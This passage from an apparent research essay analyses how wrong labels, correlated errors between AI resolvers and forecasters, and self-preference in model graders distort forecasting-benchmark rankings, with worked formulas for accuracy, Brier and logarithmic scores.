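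The cut therefore shows that FutureSearch thought some of its questions were too risky to keep, but not how many answers were wrong. The 1,417 remaining questions probably have a lower error rate than the original set, but measuring it would take a new random check.

### Why hard questions collect wrong labels

To keep a test difficult, benchmark makers often select only the questions that strong models get wrong. But a correct answer also counts as wrong when the label is wrong, so this filter keeps mislabeled questions along with hard ones.

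Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels, and a strong model appears to fail on 90% of those but on only 10% of the correctly labelled ones. If the benchmark keeps only the failures, it keeps 45 questions with wrong labels and 95 with correct ones. The share of wrong labels has risen from 5% to 45/140, or 32%. In general,

θ = π × c / f

where π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, c is the share of wrongly labelled questions that survive, f is the share of all questions that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. Here θ = 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.14 = 0.32.

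*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to test image classifiers. People had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images, and by that standard 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one common classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. By the formula, that last group contained only about a fifth of all the wrongly labelled images, but they still made up most of it because it contained fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

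Careful human selection may limit the number of wrong labels in a set built from model failures. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images of a single object from photographs that a classifier had got wrong. Guo's annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a sample, a rate no higher than in ImageNet as a whole. In ImageNet-Hard, another set built from images that models had got wrong, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label. Correcting the labels changed the models' scores more than their ranking.

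Forecasting differs from image classification because a good forecaster is sometimes wrong by chance. An event with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so a filter that keeps the worst-scored forecasts will keep some correctly labeled ones where an unlikely event happened. Wrong labels will make up a smaller share of the forecasts it keeps than in a test where the best models are nearly always right.

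Liptay and colleagues picked 200 difficult questions from BTF-2, partly because Gemini 3 Pro had scored badly on them, and ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each. On 89 of the questions, no run favoured the recorded outcome. The researchers suggest that the saved web pages may have lacked a key fact, the question may have been too hard, or something unlikely may have happened. A wrong label would produce the same pattern. If 3% of BTF-2's 1,417 labels were wrong and half of those questions were among the 200, about one in ten of the difficult questions would have a wrong label.

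However, this concentration depends on the model disagreeing with the wrong label. If the model makes the same mistake as the resolver, its forecast scores well and a difficulty filter discards the question, so the filtered set has fewer wrong labels of this kind.

### Errors in the human check

All these error rates treat a human or official answer as the truth. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) separates how often a model's answers match the truth from how often they match a human reference. Researchers can observe only how often they match the reference, and if the reference is unreliable, a closer match may not mean better answers.

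For yes-or-no questions, let h be the expert's own error rate and s the share of questions on which the expert and the resolver are both wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

d = e + h − 2s

If the resolver and the expert disagree on 4% of questions (d = 4%) and the expert is never wrong, the resolver's error rate is also 4%. If the expert is wrong on 2% of questions and the resolver gets all of those right, the resolver's error rate is only 2%. If the expert is wrong on 3% and the resolver makes the same mistake on two thirds of those, the resolver's error rate is 5%.

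In FutureSearch's check, the expert and the Gemini agents could plausibly have made some of the same mistakes. The expert worked with AI help and presumably relied on many of the same websites, so both could have resolved a question as NO only because they found no reports of the event. But the expert took much more care than the agents and caught two annulments they had missed, so the two did not always miss the same things.

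Cases with known answers can show how many errors a checker misses. Guo included such cases for the single annotator who labelled images in the ImageNet-Hard audit. The annotator accepted 4 of 14 labels known to be wrong, or 29%, and never rejected a correct one. If FutureSearch's expert missed errors at that rate, the four errors found would imply that the sample contained five or six. Looking up an event is a different task from judging a photograph, so this estimate only illustrates how large the correction could be.

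People also disagree with one another. Guo reports that two large human relabellings of ImageNet disagreed about whether the original label was right for 14% of images. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models assess their own limits, five people independently labelled 600 items and were unanimous on only 85.5%. Experts tend to be more consistent than crowds, and Cheng and colleagues found that agreement was higher among experts by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even so, Bosse and colleagues' check relied on one expert, so it can't show how often a second expert would have disagreed.

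Some questions have no clear answer, however carefully they are resolved. Wen and colleagues describe a Polymarket question on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would appear in a suit before July 2025. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. After more than $200 million in trading, UMA's voters resolved the question as NO. A test like the one Wen and colleagues ran would mark a model wrong for answering YES, though many people who saw the same photographs would have agreed with it.

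## Whether resolvers and the agents they rank make the same mistakes

When people disagree about whether Zelensky wore a suit, a forecaster's score depends on whether it interprets "suit" the way the resolver does. A wrong label improves the scores of agents that favored it, so its effect on a ranking depends on which agents make the same mistake as the resolver.

### How a forecaster can share a resolver's mistake

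Whatever misleads a resolver may already have influenced the forecast, even though the forecaster worked before the event and couldn't have misread the same report of the outcome. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and can learn the same wrong information, for example about how a government office publishes its decisions. They may also rely on the same search engine. If a question asks for the IMF's figure for Ukrainian debt but a Google snippet shows Trading Economics' figure, a forecaster and a resolver that both use the snippet will make the same mistake months apart.

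Unclear criteria have a similar effect. A forecaster that ignores the deadline for publishing October's coal figure will look right if the resolver ignores it too.

All of these overlaps become more likely when the same model is both resolver and agent. Copies of a model don't always agree, because chance affects what they write and which pages they open. The prompt also matters. In the FutureSearch test, two of the three Gemini resolvers had the same prompt. Bosse and colleagues report that these two disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions, and that each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102.

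### What exam questions show

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes, and it uses multiple-choice exams. It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each pair of models, the study counts how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

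On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce 33% agreement. On the Hugging Face board, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face board. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than company. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, rising to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 points on the Hugging Face board. If these patterns carry over to forecasting, choosing a resolver from another company will reduce shared mistakes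 but not eliminate them, especially when both models are strong.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the key for all the others, which is close to what an automated benchmark does. Each of these keys overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, and often overstated it most for models from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. The reason is simple arithmetic. For yes-or-no questions, let e be the key's error rate and r the share of the wrongly labelled questions that an agent actually got right. Then

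measured accuracy − true accuracy = e × (1 − 2r)

If the resolver labels 5% of questions wrongly, an agent that was right on 30% of those questions gains 2 points of measured accuracy, and one that was right on 60% loses 1 point. An agent that is always right scores 95%, while one that repeats all the resolver's answers scores 100%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias in per-answer grading. Their measure of similarity between two models corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

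κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Nine models graded free-text answers from 39 others to 8,707 exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Some of this could be the known tendency of models to prefer their own style of answer, but graders also tended to give higher marks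 to similar models from other families. After Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the grader and the marks it received was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. They point out that this does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

They also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

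### How much of the agreement comes from shared mistakes

These studies count a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the official key, but official keys contain errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in the key of MMLU-Pro, the exam that Goel and colleagues used, had carried over into later benchmarks. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that when the true label is uncertain, some apparent model errors are annotation errors.

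When the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to have made the same mistake. Suppose two models err independently and choose at random among the wrong options, and a random 5% of the key's answers are wrong. The table shows how often the two models would give the same answer on questions where both are marked wrong.

| Accuracy of each model | Options per question | Agreement with a correct key | Agreement with 5% of the key wrong |
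|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 33% | 37% |
| 75% | 4 | 33% | 48% |
| 90% | 4 | 33% | 78% |
| 40% | 10 | 11% | 12% |

Errors in the answer key can make independent models look highly correlated. They can also make more accurate models look more correlated, which is the pattern Kim and colleagues found. They probably explain part of the HELM result, but much less of the Hugging Face one. Goel and colleagues give accuracies of 41% and 51% for two models on similar questions. At those accuracies, a 5% error rate in the key would add only one to three points of agreement. Errors in the key also don't explain why models from the same company agree more often than equally accurate models from different companies.

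Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 recent models answer each question in ten benchmarks five times. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. The agreement that remained after this correction averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

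It was higher, at 0.17, for the pairs of models whose free-text writing was most similar in structure, and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by how much space a compression program could save by storing the two models' texts together. Even these modest figures may overstate how far models share specific mistakes, because the correction uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model still raise the figures.

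Multiple-choice tests can also create error patterns that have no equivalent in forecasting. One is a preference for certain answer letters, which a forecaster that gives a probability can't have. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, beyond overall skill. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

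The exam results are therefore good evidence that models share some mistakes, but poor evidence of how many a resolver and a forecaster share. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the 60% and 42% figures have no direct counterpart. The relevant measure for those questions is how often an agent leans the wrong way when the resolver is wrong. The models in the exam studies also answered from memory, whereas a resolver searches for information. Searching might correct a false belief that two models share, or it might lead both to the same misleading page.

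### Do forecasters make the same errors?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each of 568 resolved Metaculus questions, giving them only the title and background text. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three work as "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion depends on Spiro's definition of an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). All three models face the same outcome, so their errors are correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated. For example, if two forecasters give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither has made a mistake. Adding independent random variation with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points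 to each forecast lowers the correlation only to 0.92.

Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. Spiro's published scores, average errors and correlations imply that GPT-4o and Claude typically differed by about 25 percentage points on a question, and that each typically differed from Gemini by nearly 30. (These are root-mean-square differences, which give large gaps extra weight.) With gaps this large, a wrong label could easily have helped one model and hurt another.

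Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported among human forecasters. The comparison is fair only if that research defined errors in the same way and used similar questions.

Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because all three models were right and extremely confident, but removing those questions left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. Leaked answers can distort a comparison between models much more. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about prediction-market questions without letting them search. The gap between the leading commercial models and the small ones fell from 36% to 9% when Douven counted only questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

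All three models in Spiro's data made one clear mistake in common, overestimating the chance of YES by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The five forecasters in the FutureSearch test, including Gemini 3 Pro, also leaned towards YES. But there is no sign that Gemini leaned towards YES when resolving questions. It missed the YES on the sanctions question, and of the two flipped answers in the expert's sample, one went in each direction. So a model used in both roles doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes in both.

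When forecasters work from the same evidence, their predictions can be very similar. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, 2026) gave five models the same research on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from three different companies, made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 differed more. The best combination of five forecasts included one each from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but replacing either lowered the score by less than 0.1 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, compared with about 1.7 points for replacing Grok 4.

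This study measured how close the forecasts were. Accurate forecasters should often agree, so close forecasts don't by themselves show that models make the same mistakes. The result still matters for a benchmark that uses Gemini 3 Pro as its resolver. If GPT-5 tends to reach the same answers as Gemini, many of the same wrong labels may raise both models' scores, which would leave their order unchanged but put Grok 4 at a disadvantage.

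Forecasting agents that do their own research still make partly different errors. Liptay and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four agents and got a Brier score of 0.125, better than the best single agent's 0.130. Averaging identical forecasts would not have improved the score.

### When a model writes the test

A model can also gain an advantage by writing the questions, because it may choose subjects it knows well or use wording it finds easy to follow. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects separately from the effect of wrong labels. Seven models each generated a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, and all seven took every test. The study divided each model's accuracy by the group's average to adjust for test difficulty, then compared the result with the same ratio on tests made by people.

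On average, a model's ratio was 0.10 higher on its own mathematics test and 0.06 higher on its own language test. If the average model scores 50%, an increase of 0.10 equals about five percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by keeping the human-written questions and replacing only the answers with the model's own. They tested the effect of style by having the model reword the human questions and keeping the human answers. They tested the effect of subject matter by using the model's own questions, which OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered in place of a human.

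| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style of wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three parts add up to more than the total because Yuan and colleagues measured each one separately. Wrong labels make up 67% of the sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. This suggests that, for a forecasting benchmark, the choice of resolver matters more than the choice of question writer. But the models in this study answered exam questions themselves, and they may have been wrong far more often than a resolver that can look up the answer.

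A test can favour the model that wrote it, even when there is no answer key. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote passages in languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the passages into English, and the model that wrote each set graded the translations. On average across four languages, every model ranked itself first.

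Xu and colleagues defined self-bias as the difference between the rank a model gave itself and the average rank it got from the other two models. Claude ranked itself 0.55 places higher than the others did, GPT-4.1 0.29 places and Gemini 0.26. To isolate the effect of the passages, they replaced the model graders with MetricX-QE, an independent program that scores translations. The advantage then fell to 0.09 places for Claude, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Gemini, so most of Claude's bias came from grading, while most of GPT-4.1's came from the passages.

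The likely cause is that models write repetitively in languages they know poorly. About 22% of Gemini's passages repeated phrases many times, and Gemini translated these passages better than other models did. When Xu and colleagues used only each model's most varied passages, the advantage shrank.

The self-bias also mostly disappeared when the models wrote in English. On general chatbot tasks with English prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost none, although GPT-4.1 still ranked itself 0.2 places too high. The three models also agreed on the order of three clearly weaker ones. Forecasting questions are usually in English, so a question writer's style probably gives it little advantage. The choice of subjects could still matter, and neither study tested forecasting.

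### Gemini 3 Pro as both resolver and winner

Gemini 3 Pro determined nearly all the labels in the FutureSearch set. Three Gemini agents agreed on 1,368 of the 1,499 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 overruled the Gemini majority on about a quarter of the other 131. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked first among the forecasters, 0.015 Brier points ahead of GPT-5.

Bosse and colleagues tested the ranking by drawing 10,000 random samples from their questions, and Gemini came first in every one. This shows that its lead didn't depend on a few questions that happened to favor it. The test could not detect bias in the labels, because every sample used the same labels.

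Gemini 3 Pro was both a forecaster and a resolver, but it did its own searching only as a resolver, which limits how much it could have gained from its double role. Google released the model after FutureSearch had gathered its research, so Gemini forecast from notes that GPT-5 had collected in October. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini used the same notes. Gemini could still have gained from holding the same beliefs in both roles or from reading the criteria the same way.

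Gemini 2.5 Pro finished fourth, behind GPT-5 Mini, even though it belongs to the same model family as the resolver. Its low rank may be due to worse research, however, because it worked from its own.

Shared mistakes probably don't explain Gemini's whole lead over GPT-5, but they could explain part of it. If 2% of the labels were flipped, as in the expert's sample, they would produce the whole lead only if Gemini gave the wrong answer about 37 percentage points more probability than GPT-5 did on those questions. That seems unlikely for two models that usually forecast alike. If 7% were flipped, the upper end of the uncertainty interval, a gap of 11 points would be enough.

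Later results on the reduced set of 1,417 questions are mixed. When agents did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 won with a score of 0.131 (lower is better) against 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini had made most of the answer key. But when Liptay and colleagues gave the models the notes from the earlier test and no web access, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.141, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.153.

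The scores fit two explanations. Gemini may be better at judging a fixed set of evidence while Opus is better at finding evidence, or the labels may favor Gemini in a way that shows up only when all the agents have the same notes. The labels may also favor Opus slightly, since its predecessor settled the disputed questions.

Having a Claude model resolve all the questions again, while keeping the forecasts unchanged, would help show whether Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 because it forecasts better or because it makes the same mistakes as the Gemini resolver. A Claude model suits this test because it comes from neither Google nor OpenAI. If Gemini 3 Pro's lead stayed near 0.015 under the new answers, that would suggest better forecasting, while a sharp drop would suggest shared mistakes. The comparison would still miss mistakes that the Claude and Gemini resolvers both make, such as recording NO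 when a search finds nothing, which only careful human checking could reveal.

Neither Bosse and colleagues nor Liptay and colleagues report resolving all the questions again with another family of models. The expert's 100 answers are the only labels they describe that don't depend on Gemini. That is too few to test Gemini's lead over GPT-5, because Gemini's average score on 100 questions would have a standard error of about 0.02, which is larger than the lead.

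## When wrong labels reverse the order of two agents

An agent that shares a resolver's mistakes gains from them, but only up to a limit. When two agents are scored against the same answer key, this limit depends on the error rate and on how differently they answered the wrongly labelled questions. Wrong labels cannot fully explain a lead larger than this limit.

### Answers marked right or wrong

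On a yes-or-no test, a wrong label costs an agent a point if it gave the true answer and earns it one if it did not. This is why wrong labels add e(1 − 2r) to its accuracy, where r is again the share of the wrongly labelled questions that the agent actually got right. Subtracting agent B's measured accuracy from agent A's gives

measured gap = true gap − 2e(r_A − r_B)

If r is the same for both agents, wrong labels may change their scores but not the gap between them. Otherwise, wrong labels hurt the agent that did better on the questions the resolver got wrong.

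Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the resolver mislabels 50 of them, and agent B shares many of its mistakes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right on the 950 correctly labelled questions | 760 | 750 |
| Truly right on the 50 wrongly labelled questions | 40 | 10 |
| True accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Points received on the 50 wrongly labelled questions | 10 | 40 |
| Measured accuracy | 77% | 79% |

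Agent A is four points better than the other agent but scores two points lower on the leaderboard, even though the resolver labeled 95% of the questions correctly.

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, they can change the gap between two agents' scores by at most 2e, and only if one agent was right on every wrongly labelled question and the other on none. With an error rate of 5%, a measured lead of more than 10 percentage points must therefore belong to the better agent. A smaller lead could belong to either agent. For example, 11 wrong labels could reverse a lead of 20 questions, but only if the leader was wrong and its rival right on all 11.

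Missed annulments, which are questions the benchmark should have cancelled but didn't, can change the gap between two agents' scores less than flipped answers can. At worst, one agent gets credit for the question and the other doesn't, which moves the gap by one question, while a flipped answer can move it by two. FutureSearch's expert found two flipped answers and two missed annulments in 100 questions. At those rates, the gap could move by at most about 6 percentage points, compared with 8 if all four had been flipped answers.

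The limit rules out fewer reversals as agents improve, because the gaps between them shrink. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that labels from email users or outside adjudicators had higher error rates than the best spam filters. Two filters that are each wrong on less than 1% of messages differ by less than one point. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the limit is two points, so no measured lead between two such filters is large enough to rule out a reversal.

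### When the errors are random

If the resolver's errors have nothing to do with the agents' errors, each agent should do about as well on the wrongly labelled questions as on the rest. Then r equals the agent's true accuracy, and the formula becomes

expected measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

Dorner and Hardt (2024) derive the same result in *Don't Label Twice*. As long as the resolver is right more than half the time, random errors shrink the gap but don't change its sign. At FutureSearch's estimated error rate of 4.9%, a true gap of 4 points would shrink to about 3.6.

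A smaller gap between two agents is harder to detect because the random variation from drawing the questions stays about the same. A test therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many questions to identify the better agent with the same confidence. When e is 4.9%, that is about 23% more questions.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, studied the related problem of measuring one classifier's accuracy. They assumed a known label error rate and independent errors, calculated how many imperfectly labelled examples are worth one perfectly labelled example, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. Their assumptions imply about 1.4 for an agent with 80% accuracy and labels with a 4.9% error rate. They also derived upper and lower bounds for the case where the errors are not independent. The formula for measured accuracy implies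 that the true accuracy differs from the measured accuracy by at most the label error rate, e.

In simulations, random label errors change rankings little. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, altered the annotations that determine the correct answers and ranked the models again, 300 times at each of three noise levels. Even when 26% of the answers changed, the new rankings had a median Spearman correlation of 0.984 with the original. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity across countries, randomly flipped its judges' labels in 1,000 simulations, and the average correlation stayed between 0.933 and 0.975. As *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges, such results do not rule out systematic bias. Models ranked close together could also still swap places despite these high correlations.

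Because random errors only shrink gaps, Dorner and Hardt recommend spending a labelling budget on more questions instead of several labels per question. If resolvers are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote of three is right 99.3% of the time, which widens the expected gap by 9.5%. This helps about as much as adding 20% more questions, but the same number of labels could have covered three times as many questions. Dorner and Hardt prove their result for large budgets, and they found no exception among the nearly five billion combinations of settings they checked for smaller ones.

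Their advice assumes that adding unlabelled questions takes almost no work, which is rarely true in forecasting. FutureSearch kept only about one in nine of the questions it drafted, and every agent has to research each one. Repeated runs of the same model also tend to share errors, so a majority vote would help less than calculated here.

### Errors on the questions that separate two agents

Only the questions that exactly one of two agents got right affect their order. Dorner and Hardt use this to show when correlated errors reverse it. Let W_A be the share of questions that only agent A got right and W_B the share that only agent B got right. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of correct labels in those two groups. Then

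expected measured gap = (2q_A − 1)W_A − (2q_B − 1)W_B

If A is the better agent, W_A is larger than W_B. A therefore stays ahead if labels are at least as accurate on the questions only A got right as on those only B got right (q_A ≥ q_B), and are correct more than half the time in both groups.

In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose only A was right on 100 questions and only B was right on 60, so A leads by 40. Suppose also that the resolver mislabelled 40 of A's 100 questions and 10 of B's 60, making its labels 60% accurate on A's questions and 83% accurate on B's. A's measured lead is then 0.2 × 100 − 0.667 × 60 = −20 questions, which puts B ahead. The resolver's error rate is 5% over the whole test but 40% on the questions that only A got right.

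Dorner and Hardt think the condition usually holds. A strong classifier tends to fail on the hardest examples, and people mislabel those most often, so labels should be worse where only the weaker classifier is right. They say the condition can fail when a classifier has been trained on part of the test set. It can also fail when an agent runs on the same model as the resolver, because the two may get a hard question wrong in the same way.

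When correlated errors are strong enough to reverse the expected order, adding more questions makes the wrong result more likely. If new questions followed the same pattern as the example, B would lead in about 65% of tests with 100 questions, 94% of tests with 1,000, and almost all tests with 10,000.

### Probability forecasts

Most forecasting benchmarks score probabilities, so the arithmetic needs to cover the Brier score too. Let d be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome, such as 0.3 for a 70% forecast of an event that happened. A correctly labelled question adds d² to the agent's total. If the label is flipped, the distance becomes 1 − d, and the question adds (1 − d)² = d² + 1 − 2d. Averaged over the test, this gives

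measured Brier score = true Brier score + e(1 − 2m)

where m is the agent's average distance from the truth on the wrongly labelled questions. For two agents,

measured gap = true gap − 2e(m_A − m_B)

The gap can again change by at most 2e. It reaches that maximum only if, on every wrongly labelled question, one agent gives the true answer a probability of 100% and the other gives it 0%.

With random errors, m is the agent's average distance from the truth over all its forecasts. The effect then depends partly on *calibration*, how well an agent's probabilities match the frequency of events. Events to which a calibrated agent gives 80% happen 80% of the time. When such an agent forecasts p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p) and its expected distance is 2p(1 − p), exactly twice as much. Substituting m = 2 × BS gives

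expected measured Brier score = (1 − 4e) × true Brier score + e

Two calibrated agents keep their expected order as long as the error rate is below 25%, but the gap between them shrinks twice as fast as a gap in accuracy would. At an error rate of 4.9%, it shrinks by about a fifth.

Even random label errors can reverse the order of two uncalibrated agents. This could happen with a bold agent that always gives 95% to one side and a cautious agent that always gives 80%.

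| | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the favoured side | 95% | 80% |
| How often that side is truly right | 86% | 84.6% |
| True Brier score | 0.1285 | 0.1324 |
| Average distance from the truth (m) | 0.176 | 0.292 |
| Expected measured Brier score at a 4.9% error rate | 0.160 | 0.153 |

The bold agent is better, but the cautious one appears better at any label error rate above about 1.7%, even without shared mistakes. When an agent favoured the right side, a flipped label worsens the bold agent's score by 0.9 and the cautious agent's by 0.6. Both agents are right most of the time, so wrong labels hurt the bold agent more overall. If the test only counted correct answers, the bold agent would still lead, 82.5% to 81.2%.

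Miscalibration of this size is common. Liptay and colleagues measure it as the average squared difference between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The bold agent would score 0.008 on this measure and the cautious one 0.002. The agents tested on BTF-2, FutureSearch's set of 1,417 past questions, score between 0.002 and 0.012.

Weather forecasters face the same problem when their observations are unreliable. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, explains that proper scoring rules then reward forecasters for predicting the observations rather than the truth, so they can favour a forecaster who predicts the truth less well. For example, if an event has a 95% chance of happening and the resolver flips 4.9% of answers at random, the recorded answer will be YES 90.6% of the time, so an agent that reports 91% will get a better expected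 score than one that correctly reports 95%.

Ferro adds that scores vary with the quality of observations, which can hide real changes in performance. If a benchmark switched to a more accurate resolver between rounds, most agents' scores would improve even if their forecasts were no better. Ferro's examples include forecasts of tornadoes and ice on aircraft. A tornado in an empty area may go unreported, just as a web search may miss an obscure sanctions notice.

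Even in meteorology, few researchers had studied errors in the observations used to score forecasts when Bessac and Naveau reviewed the subject in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2021). Ramon, Ferro and others later warned against choosing reference observations arbitrarily when checking seasonal forecasts. Choosing a resolver for a forecasting benchmark is a similar decision.

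### Logarithmic scores

Under the logarithmic score, a single wrong label can reverse a lead of any size if the leader was confident enough in the true answer, because the penalty has no upper limit. The penalty on each question is −ln of the probability the agent gave to the recorded outcome. If the agent gave the true answer probability t, flipping the label adds ln(t/(1 − t)) to its penalty. This is about 1.4 for a forecast of 80%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%.

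Wrong labels can reverse the order of two agents even when both are calibrated. Suppose that, on the same questions, one agent always gives 99.9% to one side and the other always gives 95%. With correct labels, their expected log scores are 0.008 and 0.199, where lower is better, so the first agent is far ahead. If 4.9% of labels are flipped at random, the expected scores become 0.346 and 0.328, and the second agent leads. Under the Brier score, the first agent would still be ahead with the same flipped labels.

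This supports Paleka and colleagues' decision to use the Brier score for questions that a search model had resolved. A benchmark that uses the logarithmic score can limit the effect of wrong labels by capping forecasts at, say, 1% and 99%, but it then can't reward an agent for justified confidence beyond those limits.

### Errors that favour NO

A resolver that records NO when it finds no news makes errors in one direction. These errors can change the order of two agents even if the resolver misses YES answers at random. Suppose 30% of the true answers are YES, and the resolver records one in ten of those as NO but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is then 3%.

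One agent is right on 80% of both the true YES and true NO questions, for an accuracy of 80%. A second agent leans towards NO and is right on 50% of the true YES questions and 92% of the true NO questions, for an accuracy of 79.4%. All the wrong labels are on true YES questions, so r is 0.8 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. The first agent's measured accuracy falls to 78.2% while the second's stays at 79.4%, so the second agent ranks higher.

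Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse this kind of noise for classifiers in training. Let ρ₁ be the chance that a true YES becomes a NO, and ρ₀ the chance that a true NO becomes a YES. With correct labels, the most accurate policy is to answer YES whenever the chance of YES is above 50%. Natarajan and colleagues show that with noisy labels, the policy that scores best instead answers YES when that chance is above

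(1/2 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

In the example, the resolver misses 10% of true YES answers (ρ₁ = 0.1) and never records a true NO as YES (ρ₀ = 0), so the threshold rises to 56%. If it missed 40% of true YES answers, the threshold would be 83%, and the benchmark would reward agents for answering NO on many questions where YES was more likely. Natarajan and colleagues also prove that giving errors on recorded YES answers a different weight from errors on recorded NO answers restores the true order, if both error rates are known.

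Brier scores have a similar bias. When a resolver wrongly labels a YES question NO, the agent that gave YES the lower probability always gains on its rival. Any false NOs in the original FutureSearch test would therefore have hurt the forecasters that leaned most towards YES.

### Questions with many possible answers

When a question asks for a name or a figure, an agent can be wrong without matching the resolver's wrong answer. A wrong label takes a point from every agent that gave the true answer and gives one only to agents that made the same mistake. Let s be the share of the wrongly labelled questions on which an agent gave the recorded answer. Then

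measured accuracy = true accuracy + e(s − r)

On yes-or-no questions, s is always 1 − r, which gives the earlier formula. With more options, s can be close to zero. If agents and resolver err independently and pick at random among the wrong options, the gap between two agents is multiplied by 1 − ek/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. At an error rate of 5%, the gap shrinks by 10% with two options, 6.7% with four, and close to 5% with very many.

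Mistakes that an agent shares with the resolver can still reverse the order. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the first example asked for names, and the resolver recorded the wrong name for 50 of them. Agent A was right on 40 of those and never matched the resolver's mistake, so its total falls from 800 to 760. Agent B was right on 10, so it loses 10 points, but it gains a point each time it gave the same wrong name as the resolver. If that happened on 10 questions, its total stays at 760 and the two agents tie. If it happened on 30, Agent B wins with 780.

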